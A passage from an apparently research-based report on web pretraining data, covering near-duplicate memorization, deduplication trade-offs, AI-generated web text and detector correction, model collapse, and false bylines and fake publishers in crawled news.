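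However, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that in a further test of these models, deduplication reduced memorization of text that C4 repeated up to about 100 times, but not of text repeated more often, probably because it missed some near-copies.

### What the surviving copies do

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, later measured how much those near-copies add to memorization. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and trained four small models further on data that included the passages and altered versions of them. They measured memorization by how easily an attacker could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on a passage. A version with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. A version with half the tokens replaced still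 added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

Changing every tenth word of a copy cuts MinHash's chance of detecting it to 0.2%, but the altered copy still has more than half of an exact copy's effect on memorization. Such copies are common in the SlimPajama dataset, even though its builders had already deduplicated it. For a passage with 1,000 exact copies, Shilov and colleagues found an average of 3,000 more that differed by about a tenth, and more than 20,000 that differed by up to half.

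They also found that shared words mattered much more than shared meaning, which suggests that a thorough paraphrase adds little to memorization. But more capable models may learn in much the same way from the original and the paraphrase. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a text and its translation would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn the same thing from two texts without being able to recite either. MinHash can't match a text with its translation, since the two share almost no shingles.

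Repetition also wastes computing power, most of all when documents are repeated a moderate number of times. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, set aside 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents, then varied how many times each document appeared. For their largest model, about 155 repetitions of a pool of 4.5 million tokens did the most damage. The model performed no better than one trained without repetition using two thirds as much computing power. Repeating a larger pool a few times or a tiny pool thousands of times did less harm. The one-third loss is a rough estimate, since it depends on a curve fitted to six training runs, and the largest model had only 344 million parameters.

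### When removing more copies doesn't help

Removing every copy from the whole collection hardly improved model performance when Penedo and colleagues tried it for FineWeb, although the results above seem to favor it. They worked backward through 96 crawls, from newest to oldest, and removed any page that resembled one they had already kept. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. They then compared a model trained on 350 billion tokens of the remaining data with one trained on data with all the copies left in.

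Researchers trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that survived deduplication in a crawl from late 2013. They trained another on text that had been removed from the same crawl, after deduplicating that text separately. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. When the researchers looked at the surviving text, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

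The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online. Newer copies of the 2013 pages survived elsewhere in the collection, but the good text had lost most of its share of the data. Suppose a good page appears in all 96 crawls, and each crawl also has one page of random keywords that never appears again. Half of these documents are good before deduplication across crawls, but only one in 97 is good afterward.

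Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and raised performance to match that of a model trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of copies, and that deduplicating clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Lighter ways of removing copies across crawls, such as keeping one page per address, also lowered the scores.

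The experiment may understate the harm of keeping copies, as Penedo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of the full 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies would appear in it fewer than two times on average. Training on the full collection would include the page 100 times.

Other comparisons are hard to interpret. In *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline that removed copies across crawls scored 48.53 against FineWeb's 48.05, but it covered only two crawls and used different filters. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares the DCLM collection with a more thoroughly deduplicated version. After one pass through the data, the original scored higher on a group of benchmarks, 55.0 to 53.3. After ten passes, the deduplicated version scored higher, 49.5 to 49.0, and the paper concludes that deduplication helps when a model is trained on the same data many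 times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the deduplicated version still scored lower after ten passes, 51.4 to 52.9.

### Using the number of copies as a signal

A dataset builder can remove the copies, record how many there were, and decide how often to repeat each text. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, calls this control over repetition the most important benefit of deduplication.

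*FineWeb2* (2025) describes how to use the number of copies of a text to decide how often to repeat it, in a collection that covers more than 1,000 languages. An earlier scheme repeated texts more often if they had more copies, up to 10 times for those with over 1,000. The FineWeb2 team found that the most-copied texts were generally of lower quality, so for each number of copies they measured the share of texts their quality rules rejected. In French, the rules rejected an unusually large share of texts with only one copy and of the most-copied texts, and a smaller share of those in between. Most other languages they checked showed a similar pattern.

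The team repeated texts 10 times if texts with the same number of copies had the lowest rejection rate, and used them once if that rate was above average. The rest fell in between. This generally improved benchmark results, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

A moderate number of copies can be a good sign because it may mean that someone kept a page online for years or that other publishers thought it worth reprinting. Texts with only one copy include useful pages, such as the rules of a local sports league, but also pages of random keywords. Very large numbers of copies usually come from software. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, all in OSCAR, another web collection. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese collection, gives more weight to texts with more copies but caps the weight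 for very large clusters, which it treats as likely spam or boilerplate.

None of these counts distinguishes one page that appeared in 20 crawls from one article that appeared on 20 scraper sites. The first suggests that a publisher maintains the page, while the second may be the work of one farm. FineWeb2's quality rules check form, so they would probably pass a fluent stolen article, which could then be repeated more often in the training data because it has many copies. Counting hosts and crawls separately would help, although a farm can own many hosts. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) treats the number of copies as one quality signal among many, which seems safer than basing a page's weight on that number alone. The weight matters for facts as well as style, since repetition can affect which version of a claim a model learns.

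### Losing the original source

The similarity between pages A and B is the same whether A copied B or B copied A. Deduplication can therefore show that two pages share a text, but not which had it first. A search engine can keep both and decide later which to show, but the builder of a training collection usually keeps one and needs a rule for choosing it.

Penedo and colleagues kept a random page from each cluster, and the Olmo 3 team also chose arbitrarily. If a cluster contains one original and nine scraped copies, a random choice keeps the original one time in ten. The builders of Wieszcz-XIX kept the longest version, which makes sense for scanned books, but on the web it would favor the scraper that added the most boilerplate. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) and *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describe keeping the most recently crawled version. That works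 well when a publisher has corrected a page, but it favors the scraper if the original has gone offline. Keeping the oldest version would often be a better guess, although a crawler may reach the scraper first.

Each FineWeb record includes the address of the page that was kept. If that page belongs to a scraper, the newspaper's article is listed under the scraper's site, along with any false byline in the text. A builder who deduplicates first and filters by site afterward could then lose the article altogether, because the filter rejects the site with the only remaining copy. If the filter misses the site, the good reporting makes the scraper's address look more reliable than it is.

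Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated passages could delete only the attribution and leave the content, because text giving attribution often appears in many documents. Their method also deletes a shared passage from one of the two pages without checking which page had it first, so the original article could lose a paragraph that the scraped copy keeps.

Keeping the addresses of all the copies would preserve some evidence of which one is the original. The software behind Fine PT-PT Web can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster. A dataset builder could then compare the dates on which the crawler first found each copy, or check which host has more links from unrelated sites. Neither test would be conclusive, but both should usually do better than a random choice.

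## Generated filler: how much there is and what repeated training on it does

Deduplication can find scraped copies because the same text exists elsewhere, but it has nothing to match when a program writes new text for every page. Such filler is older than chatbots, but language models have made it so fluent that researchers need special software even to estimate how much there is.

### From templates to language models

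Templates and word spinners were the first filler programs, and both leave traces. Templates produce large clusters of near-copies, and a spinner may turn "stock market" into "supply bazaar", which readers will notice.

Bulk machine translation came next. Free online translation, available since late 1997, lets a publisher turn one article into pages in thirty languages. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for such pages in Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They started with pairs of sentences that a program had matched as translations, then joined overlapping pairs into groups. If "hello" matched "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, all three went into the same group. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57% of the sentences were in groups covering at least three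 languages.

The more languages a group of translations covered, the worse the translations were. An automatic quality score averaged 74.5 for groups of two languages and 68.3 for groups of eight or more, which suggests that software had produced most of the translations in the large groups. Conversation and opinion were also more common in larger groups, making up 22.5% of the English sentences in the smallest groups and 40.1% in the largest. When Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 of these sentences, most came from articles that required little effort or expertise, such as six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers produced the articles in English for advertising revenue and translated them to earn more, but their evidence about motive is limited.

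This matters most for languages with little text online. In the ten languages with the least text in the collection, the average translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most. A model learning one of the smaller languages may get much of its text from bad translations of filler, such as boating tips.

A content farm that uses a language model no longer needs a source article, and the text reads well. The 2025 study *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* examined sites that consist mostly of such text. It reports that some seem to exist for advertising revenue, but does not settle who makes them or why.

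### How AI detectors work and how to correct their errors

An AI detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram, a commercial detector with an open version, is a classifier trained on labeled examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars needs no labeled examples. It uses two language models, measuring how improbable the text is under one and dividing by how improbable the other model's predictions are at the same points. Machine text tends to have a low ratio. The division helps because an article on an unusual subject is improbable whoever wrote it.

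Both detectors give a score, and the user chooses a threshold for flagging a page. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI text that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human text that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of AI pages, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

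Suppose the open version of Pangram flags 2,500 of 10,000 English pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured its sensitivity as 0.725 on labeled AI text in English. It also flagged 4.5% of English pages crawled before 2022, when the web held very little AI text, so its specificity is about 0.955. The estimate is then

p = (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.205 / 0.68 = 0.30

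That means about 3,015 AI pages, of which the detector caught 2,186 and missed 829. It also flagged 314 human pages by mistake. If it had flagged only 500 of the 10,000 pages, p would be 0.7%, and almost 90% of the flagged pages would be false alarms.

Both error rates are hard to measure. Pangram's developers had trained the open version on part of EditLens, one of the test collections. If Visokay and colleagues had counted its results there, its sensitivity would have been 0.899, and the estimate in the example would fall from 30% to 24%. False alarms are also more common on real web pages than on test texts. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold for English to flag 1% of human test texts, but the detector flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so the detector may be reacting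 to site templates.

### How much AI text the web contains

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate form of this correction on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of the pages Common Crawl had captured. To get enough pages from well-linked sites, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank and sampled each tier separately. They weighted the results to match the mix of pages in each crawl.

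The open version of Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored those that contained English. A Bayesian model treated whether each page was AI-generated as unknown, and estimated the share of AI pages together with the detectors' error rates. It used the 30 crawls before 2022 to estimate false alarms and labeled test collections to estimate missed AI text. The model let false alarm rates vary with a page's language, length, domain type and PageRank tier. It also let all the error rates shift once after 2021, in case the detectors worked differently on newer text.

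The model estimates that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
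| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The two least central tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. Language, length and type of domain explain very little of the gap between tiers. After adjusting for them, Visokay and colleagues still estimate 11.1% for the most central tier and 26.7% for the least central. Pages from poorly linked hosts did slightly better than random pages in experiments by Badoni and colleagues, but a builder who looks there for rare facts will also collect more AI text.

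The 95% range probably makes the estimate look more certain than it is. When a detector flags more pages in later crawls, either AI text has become more common or the detector is making more false alarms. Nobody has labeled a sample of recent web pages with their true origin, so the model relies on assumptions to separate the two explanations. Visokay and colleagues tried many versions of their model, and every version that let error rates shift once and the share of AI text change over time gave an estimate between 22.3% and 24.2%. The version with no shift in error rates gave 27.7% but fit the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false alarm rate drift from crawl to crawl, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%.

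The second detector, Binoculars, doesn't help much. It caught 34% to 73% of AI text in the test collections, but in the latest crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram had flagged. By the model's estimate, Binoculars works little better than chance on most of these pages, so the result depends almost entirely on Pangram. False alarms could hardly explain the whole increase, since ordinary human writing would have had to become far more like a chatbot's within four years. I would still treat 24% as a rough figure.

 

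The figure also covers more than filler, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a language model edited. Visokay and colleagues don't report those separately. In one test, Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a language model had written less than a quarter of the text. The total may therefore include a shop's page because its owner asked a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph about opening hours.

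AI text also differs from farm text, so the share of farm pages could be higher or lower than the share of AI pages. The two least central tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. If the salon's owner used a chatbot to describe the services, the page is still an honest description of a real salon. But a farm that pays freelancers or copies old articles adds nothing to the 24%. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) comes closer to measuring farms, because it looks for whole sites that consist mostly of machine text.

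### Why other studies give different figures

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the open version of Pangram on 10,000 English pages from July 2026, and it flagged 10%. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English pages a month later. Detector errors explain little of this gap. Pew reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and with a sensitivity of 0.725, the formula above raises 10% only to about 13%.

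The choice of text probably matters more. Bestvater and colleagues scored Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, in which menus and notices can dilute an AI-written article. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped short pages. The two teams also set different thresholds. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without extraction or a minimum length, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. That is still more than 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Their main estimate is more relevant to training data, because dataset builders usually extract the main text too. Neither study shows how much AI text remains after filtering and deduplication.

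Studies of newly published pages give higher figures than studies of the whole web, because most of the web is older than ChatGPT. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. Graphite, a marketing agency, ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Bestvater and colleagues looked separately at pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

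| Study | New pages examined | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived around mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a July 2026 crawl, dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles dated early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | 50% |

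Graphite has the strictest definition and the highest figure, so the difference must come largely from its choice of pages. It kept only articles and lists that had a publication date and were labelled as articles in the page's code. Publishers who want search traffic have more reason to add such labels than a hair salon does. Bestvater and colleagues also depended on dates, which only 10% to 15% of pages supply in their code. Dolezal and colleagues avoided this problem by using the archive's record of when it first saved each page, although a page may already be years old by then.

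Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI share of all pages had sped up. If half of all new pages were AI text and the crawl replaced old pages at a steady rate, the overall share should grow more slowly as it approached 50%. Both findings can be true if AI text is now spreading fastest on pages that aren't articles, such as shop and company pages, or if owners are rewriting old pages with chatbots.

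Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages resembled each other in meaning more than human pages did, with an average similarity score of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Months with more AI text did not have a higher rate of false statements, but that comparison covers only 33 months and relies on 50 fact-checkers who each judged claims from five articles, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

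### What happens when models train on model output

If AI pages are more alike than human ones, a model that trains on them may produce even less varied text, which then becomes training data for the next model. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the decline was minor.

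Rare content disappears first, partly by chance. If a model learns the frequency of every word perfectly and generates a new collection of the same size, a word that appeared once in the original will appear once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn it, and the word is lost. A word that appeared ten times has only about one chance in 22,000 of vanishing in a single generation. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original text. By this reasoning, the rules of a local sports league could disappear after one or two generations, long before a celebrity's name would.

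All of this assumes that each generation of text replaces the one before. On the web, new pages mostly join old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two cases, using language models and a simple linear model in which the error can be calculated. Let E be the squared error that random noise causes in the first generation. If each new dataset replaces the last, every generation adds another E, and the error after k generations is kE. If the builder keeps all the earlier data, the batch added in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise moves the result 1/i as far and adds only E/i² to the squared error:

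total error ≤ E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < 1.65E

After ten generations, the error is 10E if new data replaces old data and at most 1.55E if the data accumulates. The language models in the study also avoided collapse when data accumulated.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the calculation above, because an error can stay below a limit and still stop falling. But avoiding a downward spiral is a low standard for a builder who pays for more data to get a better model. The two sides often mean different things by "collapse", and *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research. It argues that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all the earlier data.

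Newer papers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and cites a proof that stability requires a high enough share of real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), which studies image generators, suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data.

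Average scores can also hide damage. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on accumulated synthetic data tended to get better at the school mathematics skills it was already good at and worse at its weak ones. This suggests that accumulation doesn't protect every skill. However, the experiment tested the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so pretraining might work differently.

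A sudden collapse looks unlikely for web data because old human text remains in the archives and builders keep using it. A gradual loss of rare material is more plausible, because a builder who draws a fixed number of pages from a new crawl now gets about a quarter fewer purely human pages. The experiments also don't account for the web's AI text coming from many different models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this. Different models might fill each other's gaps or have the same ones.

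### Filler and deliberate synthetic text

Developers also generate training text on purpose, and the risks are different because they can check it. For example, a developer could have a model write 10,000 arithmetic problems with solutions and keep only those whose answers a calculator confirms. The calculator adds information the model may not have had, so the next model can learn from the results instead of repeating the first one's mistakes. A content farm has no reason to check its answers if wrong ones earn as much from advertising as right ones.

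*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes such checks in a simple linear model. Training on verified data improves the model at first, but over many rounds the model moves toward the estimate built into the verifier. If the verifier is biased, the gains level off and may reverse. A calculator can verify arithmetic almost perfectly, but no comparable verifier exists for most subjects that web pages cover.

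Developers also know which of their training texts are synthetic. They can limit the share, aim the text at a model's weak skills, or remove it if results get worse. With web filler, they have to rely on a detector or the crawl date. The DCLM pool, for instance, stops before 2023 and so contains very little language-model text. That makes it safer to train on, but Mohri and colleagues' failure to find much harmful false text there is therefore weak evidence about newer crawls. Content farms can fake the date printed on a page but not the crawl date, which Common Crawl records. However, a model trained only on old crawls would lack information about everything since.

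## False bylines, dates and publisher names

Unlike the crawl date, almost every label on a page, including the author's name, the publication date and the publication's name, comes from the publisher, and hardly anyone else checks it.

### Who fills in the labels

Readers of the article by the invented Dr Weiss see a byline and perhaps a short biography. Her name probably also appears twice in the page's code, in a meta tag (a line that browsers don't display) and in the schema.org fields. Search companies launched schema.org in 2011 as a vocabulary that lets software read basic facts about a page, such as its author, its date and whether it is a news article.

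Publishing software usually fills in every copy of a name on a page from one form, so a name that appears in four places still has only one source. Honest publishers can be careless with the copies hidden in a page's code. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates fake writers for Futurism, a technology news site. The page's code lists both reporters in one author tag but only one of them in another.

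| Label | Who fills it in | Who checks it | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible byline | Writer, editor or template | The publisher, if anyone | Sometimes, as ordinary words |
| Biography | Writer, editor or template | The publisher, if anyone | Often, if it is in full sentences |
| Meta tags | Publishing software | Usually nobody | Rarely |
| schema.org fields | Publishing software | Search engines, mainly for format | Rarely |
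| Publication date | Publishing software, but the publisher can change it | Usually nobody | Sometimes, as ordinary words |
| Domain name | Whoever registers or buys it | The crawler, by connecting to it | Only if the builder adds it to the text |

The domain name is the only label in the table that a crawler verifies, because it has to connect to the domain to fetch the page. This shows that the page came from whoever controls the domain, but it doesn't identify them, and control of a domain can be sold.

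Search engine companies learned from the keywords meta tag not to trust hidden labels. In the 1990s, several search engines used this list of words to identify a page's topic. Publishers filled it with popular but unrelated search terms, which readers never saw. Google announced in 2009 that it ignored the tag when ranking pages. A visible false byline is slightly riskier for a publisher because a reader may look up the author, but a false author name in hidden code carries almost no risk.

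### False publishers

In October 2026, NPR reported on sites that posed as local news and promoted political candidates. One site's source code labeled its pages as news articles. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) had already cited a count by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, of at least 1,265 partisan sites made to look like impartial local news. The United States had 1,213 local daily newspapers at the time.

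The evidence that exposes such a site is often found outside the site itself. News From The States describes at least six sites, with names like Ohio Pulse and Peach State Post, that the political group One Nation ran in states with important Senate races. The newsletter Popular Information identified them from the disclosures in their advertisements on Meta's platforms. A training collection could include every page of Ohio Pulse but none of those advertisements.

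NPR also found that ChatGPT cited the network in about half of its tests. The tests involved live search, in which a chatbot looks up pages while it answers, so they don't show what any model learned in pretraining. A chatbot can cite a page on the day it appears, before any model has trained on it, and a page in the pretraining data can influence an answer that cites nothing. Hidden labels may well matter more in live search, because a search engine reads the page's code.

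Most false publishers seem to exist to earn advertising money rather than to win votes. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), the journalist Jean-Marc Manach reports identifying more than 15,000 French sites that publish AI-generated news. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Even if "most" means barely half, each operator runs at least 25 sites on average. When the same claim appears in a dataset under 25 publishers' names, all 25 may therefore belong to one operator.

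Brown Brothers Media, the company that Harrison Dupré and Christian investigated, bought real publications instead of inventing them. It chose sites known for a subject such as space travel or parenting, then filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company said its network received more than 50 million page views a month. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), a follow-up to the investigation, reports that the sites often appeared at the top of the "For You" tab in Google News. The company had stopped publishing by the end of September 2026.

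These domain names are genuine but misleading. One of the sites, Space Daily, has been running for more than three decades, so its domain includes both articles from before the sale and AI text from after it. Any score for the whole host is the same for both. Crawl dates could separate them better, since a page that Common Crawl first fetched before the sale can't have come from the new owner.

### Invented and borrowed authors

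Space Daily's new owner also invented experts. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, describes "Dr. Katherine Chen", whose biography listed fifteen years designing systems for deep space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly a medical researcher at the European Space Agency, but the agency told Tangermann it had no record of him. The company then admitted that until May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people, and that some credentials were false.

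Admissions like this are rare. The company also deleted articles and author profiles in bulk, but deleting a page does not remove it from earlier crawls. If Common Crawl fetched Dr Chen's articles before the deletions, a dataset builder can still use them and cannot tell from the archived pages that she doesn't exist.

*Sports Illustrated* published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. Its publisher blamed a supplier, AdVon, and said AdVon had let writers use pen names to protect their privacy, according to Santa Clara University's *Authenticity in the AI content era will not come cheap*. Reporting by Futurism, which downes.ca quotes, makes that explanation hard to believe. In a training video, an AdVon manager used the company's publishing software to open an article on the best yoga mats. The software's source field for the article contained "AI", but the public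 byline was "Damon Ward", whose portrait was for sale on a site for AI-generated headshots.

Some farms use the names of real people. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* describes a site called Sriwijaya News that credits dozens of articles a day to the television journalist Christiane Amanpour, on topics from soccer to Bitcoin prices. Looking up the author doesn't reveal that the byline is false, because Amanpour is a real journalist with excellent credentials.

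An article with a real byline on a respected site can also quote a person who doesn't exist. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, traced a widely quoted psychology expert to a website for art materials. Anyone checking whether she was real would have found several well-known publications quoting her. The EFF, a digital rights group, found five invented EFF staff members in two months of articles on one site, News-USA Today.

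Real bylines can also be mistaken for fake ones. Business Insider deleted at least 34 articles under 13 bylines after publishing work by a fake journalist called "Margaux Blanchard", according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider deletes dozens of articles after AI scam probe*. *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines* (Roush, 2025) quotes reporters who found that one of the 13 had social media accounts, books for sale and a Wikipedia article, which suggests that not all of them were invented. A program that deleted every author it couldn't verify would probably remove many real people, since most people who write on the web have a much smaller public record than that.

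### Default names and false dates

Language models often choose the same names when they invent an expert. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. Earlier observers had noticed the same pattern with "Dr. Sarah Chen", and one of the five invented EFF employees was called Sarah Chen.

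Brzozowski and Chung then searched for these names online. A Spanish-language volcano site that predates chatbots now introduces Dr. Elena Vasquez as a team member who spent three months on the rim of a volcano. Brzozowski and Chung searched only for pages with these names, so their results can't show how common such pages are. Some results were novels, where an invented person is no problem, and real people also have these names.

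The clearest evidence of false dates comes from Zenodo, a research repository that CERN operates. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records presented as papers from two journals that don't exist. Uploaders enter the publication dates themselves, and the dates on these records ranged from 2020 to 2023. But a separate server records when each paper's permanent identifier was registered, and 99% were registered in March or April 2026. The most frequent listed author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers.

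The case is convincing because the journals do not exist. The gap between the two dates alone would prove little, since researchers do upload old papers years later. A dataset builder who tried to collect only human writing by accepting papers dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could include these records. Filtering by the server's date instead would exclude nearly all of them.

### What extraction keeps

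Extraction discards most of the hidden labels, but sometimes leaves some in the text. *ReScraper* (2026) warns in its instructions for grading extractors that extracted text may contain hidden parts of the page.

Whether a visible byline stays in the extracted text depends on the extraction tool. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner et al., 2026) lists the tools used for the main open collections. Nemotron-CC uses jusText, which splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, links and share of very common words. "By Dr Anna Weiss" is short, may be a link and contains almost no common words, so jusText will probably drop it. It is more likely to keep an author biography written in full sentences, which looks much more like part of an article.

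C4's builders started from Common Crawl's own plain text, which includes most of what a reader sees, and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. This rule also deletes a bare byline but keeps a sentence like "Dr Weiss has treated patients for twenty years." In both collections, the false credentials are more likely to survive than the name above the article.

FineWeb extracts text from web pages with Trafilatura, and DCLM uses Resiliparse. In *WCXB* (2026), a test of extraction tools, Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the snippets of menus and other clutter that it should have removed, and Trafilatura kept 6.6%. The test didn't measure bylines separately, but the results suggest that DCLM's text contains more of what surrounds an article than FineWeb's does.

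Removing author information after articles are collected is slow. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) collected 3,314 news articles from 131 outlets and found that many still contained advertisements or information about the author. The team read articles from each outlet, listed the phrases that came before and after the real text, and cut the articles at those points. This method is practical for 131 outlets but not for the 40.2 million hosts in a Common Crawl snapshot.

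Dataset builders often store a few labels beside each page's text. FineWeb keeps the page's address, and Li, Gardner and colleagues identified DCLM's pages by record number and crawl date. A model doesn't train on these labels unless the builder places them before the text, a practice called metadata conditioning. A false byline in the article, or a misleading address placed before it, should therefore affect the model more than anything in the page's hidden code.

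Hidden labels can still affect which pages a dataset builder chooses. Graphite, for instance, selected its sample of articles partly by the label in each page's code. If a builder collected news the same way, any site could qualify by adding the label.

### Grover, a model trained on labels

An early language model shows what can happen when builders keep the labels. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover to study how a propagandist might use such a model. They collected 120 gigabytes of news from Common Crawl and extracted each article's domain, date, authors and headline along with its body. Grover then learned the joint probability

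p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

During training, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and had Grover predict one group and then the other. They also left out some fields at random. This let Grover fill in whichever field was missing. Given a domain, a date and an anti-vaccine headline, it could write the article and then generate a suitable author for it. Grover predicts a byline the same way it predicts other text, so the name can be plausible but false.

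Labels such as the headline and the author's name made the article's text somewhat easier to predict. Zellers and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The labels lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9, and the largest model reached 8.7, so the improvement was less than 10%. Much of that may have come from the headline, which reveals the topic. The result doesn't show how much the author's name contributed.

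Zellers and colleagues limited their collection to 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed, which was a sensible way to avoid junk in 2019. The same filter in mid-2026 could have let in Space Daily articles with Dr Chen's name in the author field.

### What a model could learn about authorship

A model could learn facts about people who don't exist. Suppose a farm puts the same 40-word biography of the fictitious Dr Weiss under every article, and each page has 600 words in total. Two such pages share 36 of their 1,156 distinct five-word shingles, a similarity of 0.03, so MinHash deduplication will keep both. A model trained on 1,000 of these pages trains on the biography 1,000 times, which makes it easy to memorize. Removing repeated passages, as the Olmo 3 team did, would catch many of these biographies, unless the farm reworded them for each article.

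A model could also connect a real person with text she never wrote. At two dozen articles a day, Sriwijaya News would publish more than 8,700 a year under Amanpour's name. A model trained on them might become worse at imitating her writing or describing her interests. The effect may be small for someone so famous, since the web contains plenty of genuine material about her, but it would be much larger for a little-known scientist with three pages online.

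Dataset builders can't easily detect false bylines by checking whether the style fits the name. *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?* (2022) tested programs that guess who wrote a text, using blog posts and tweets. When a language model imitated a particular author, the programs frequently credited that author with the text. The study used GPT-2-generation models, and current ones are far better at imitation.

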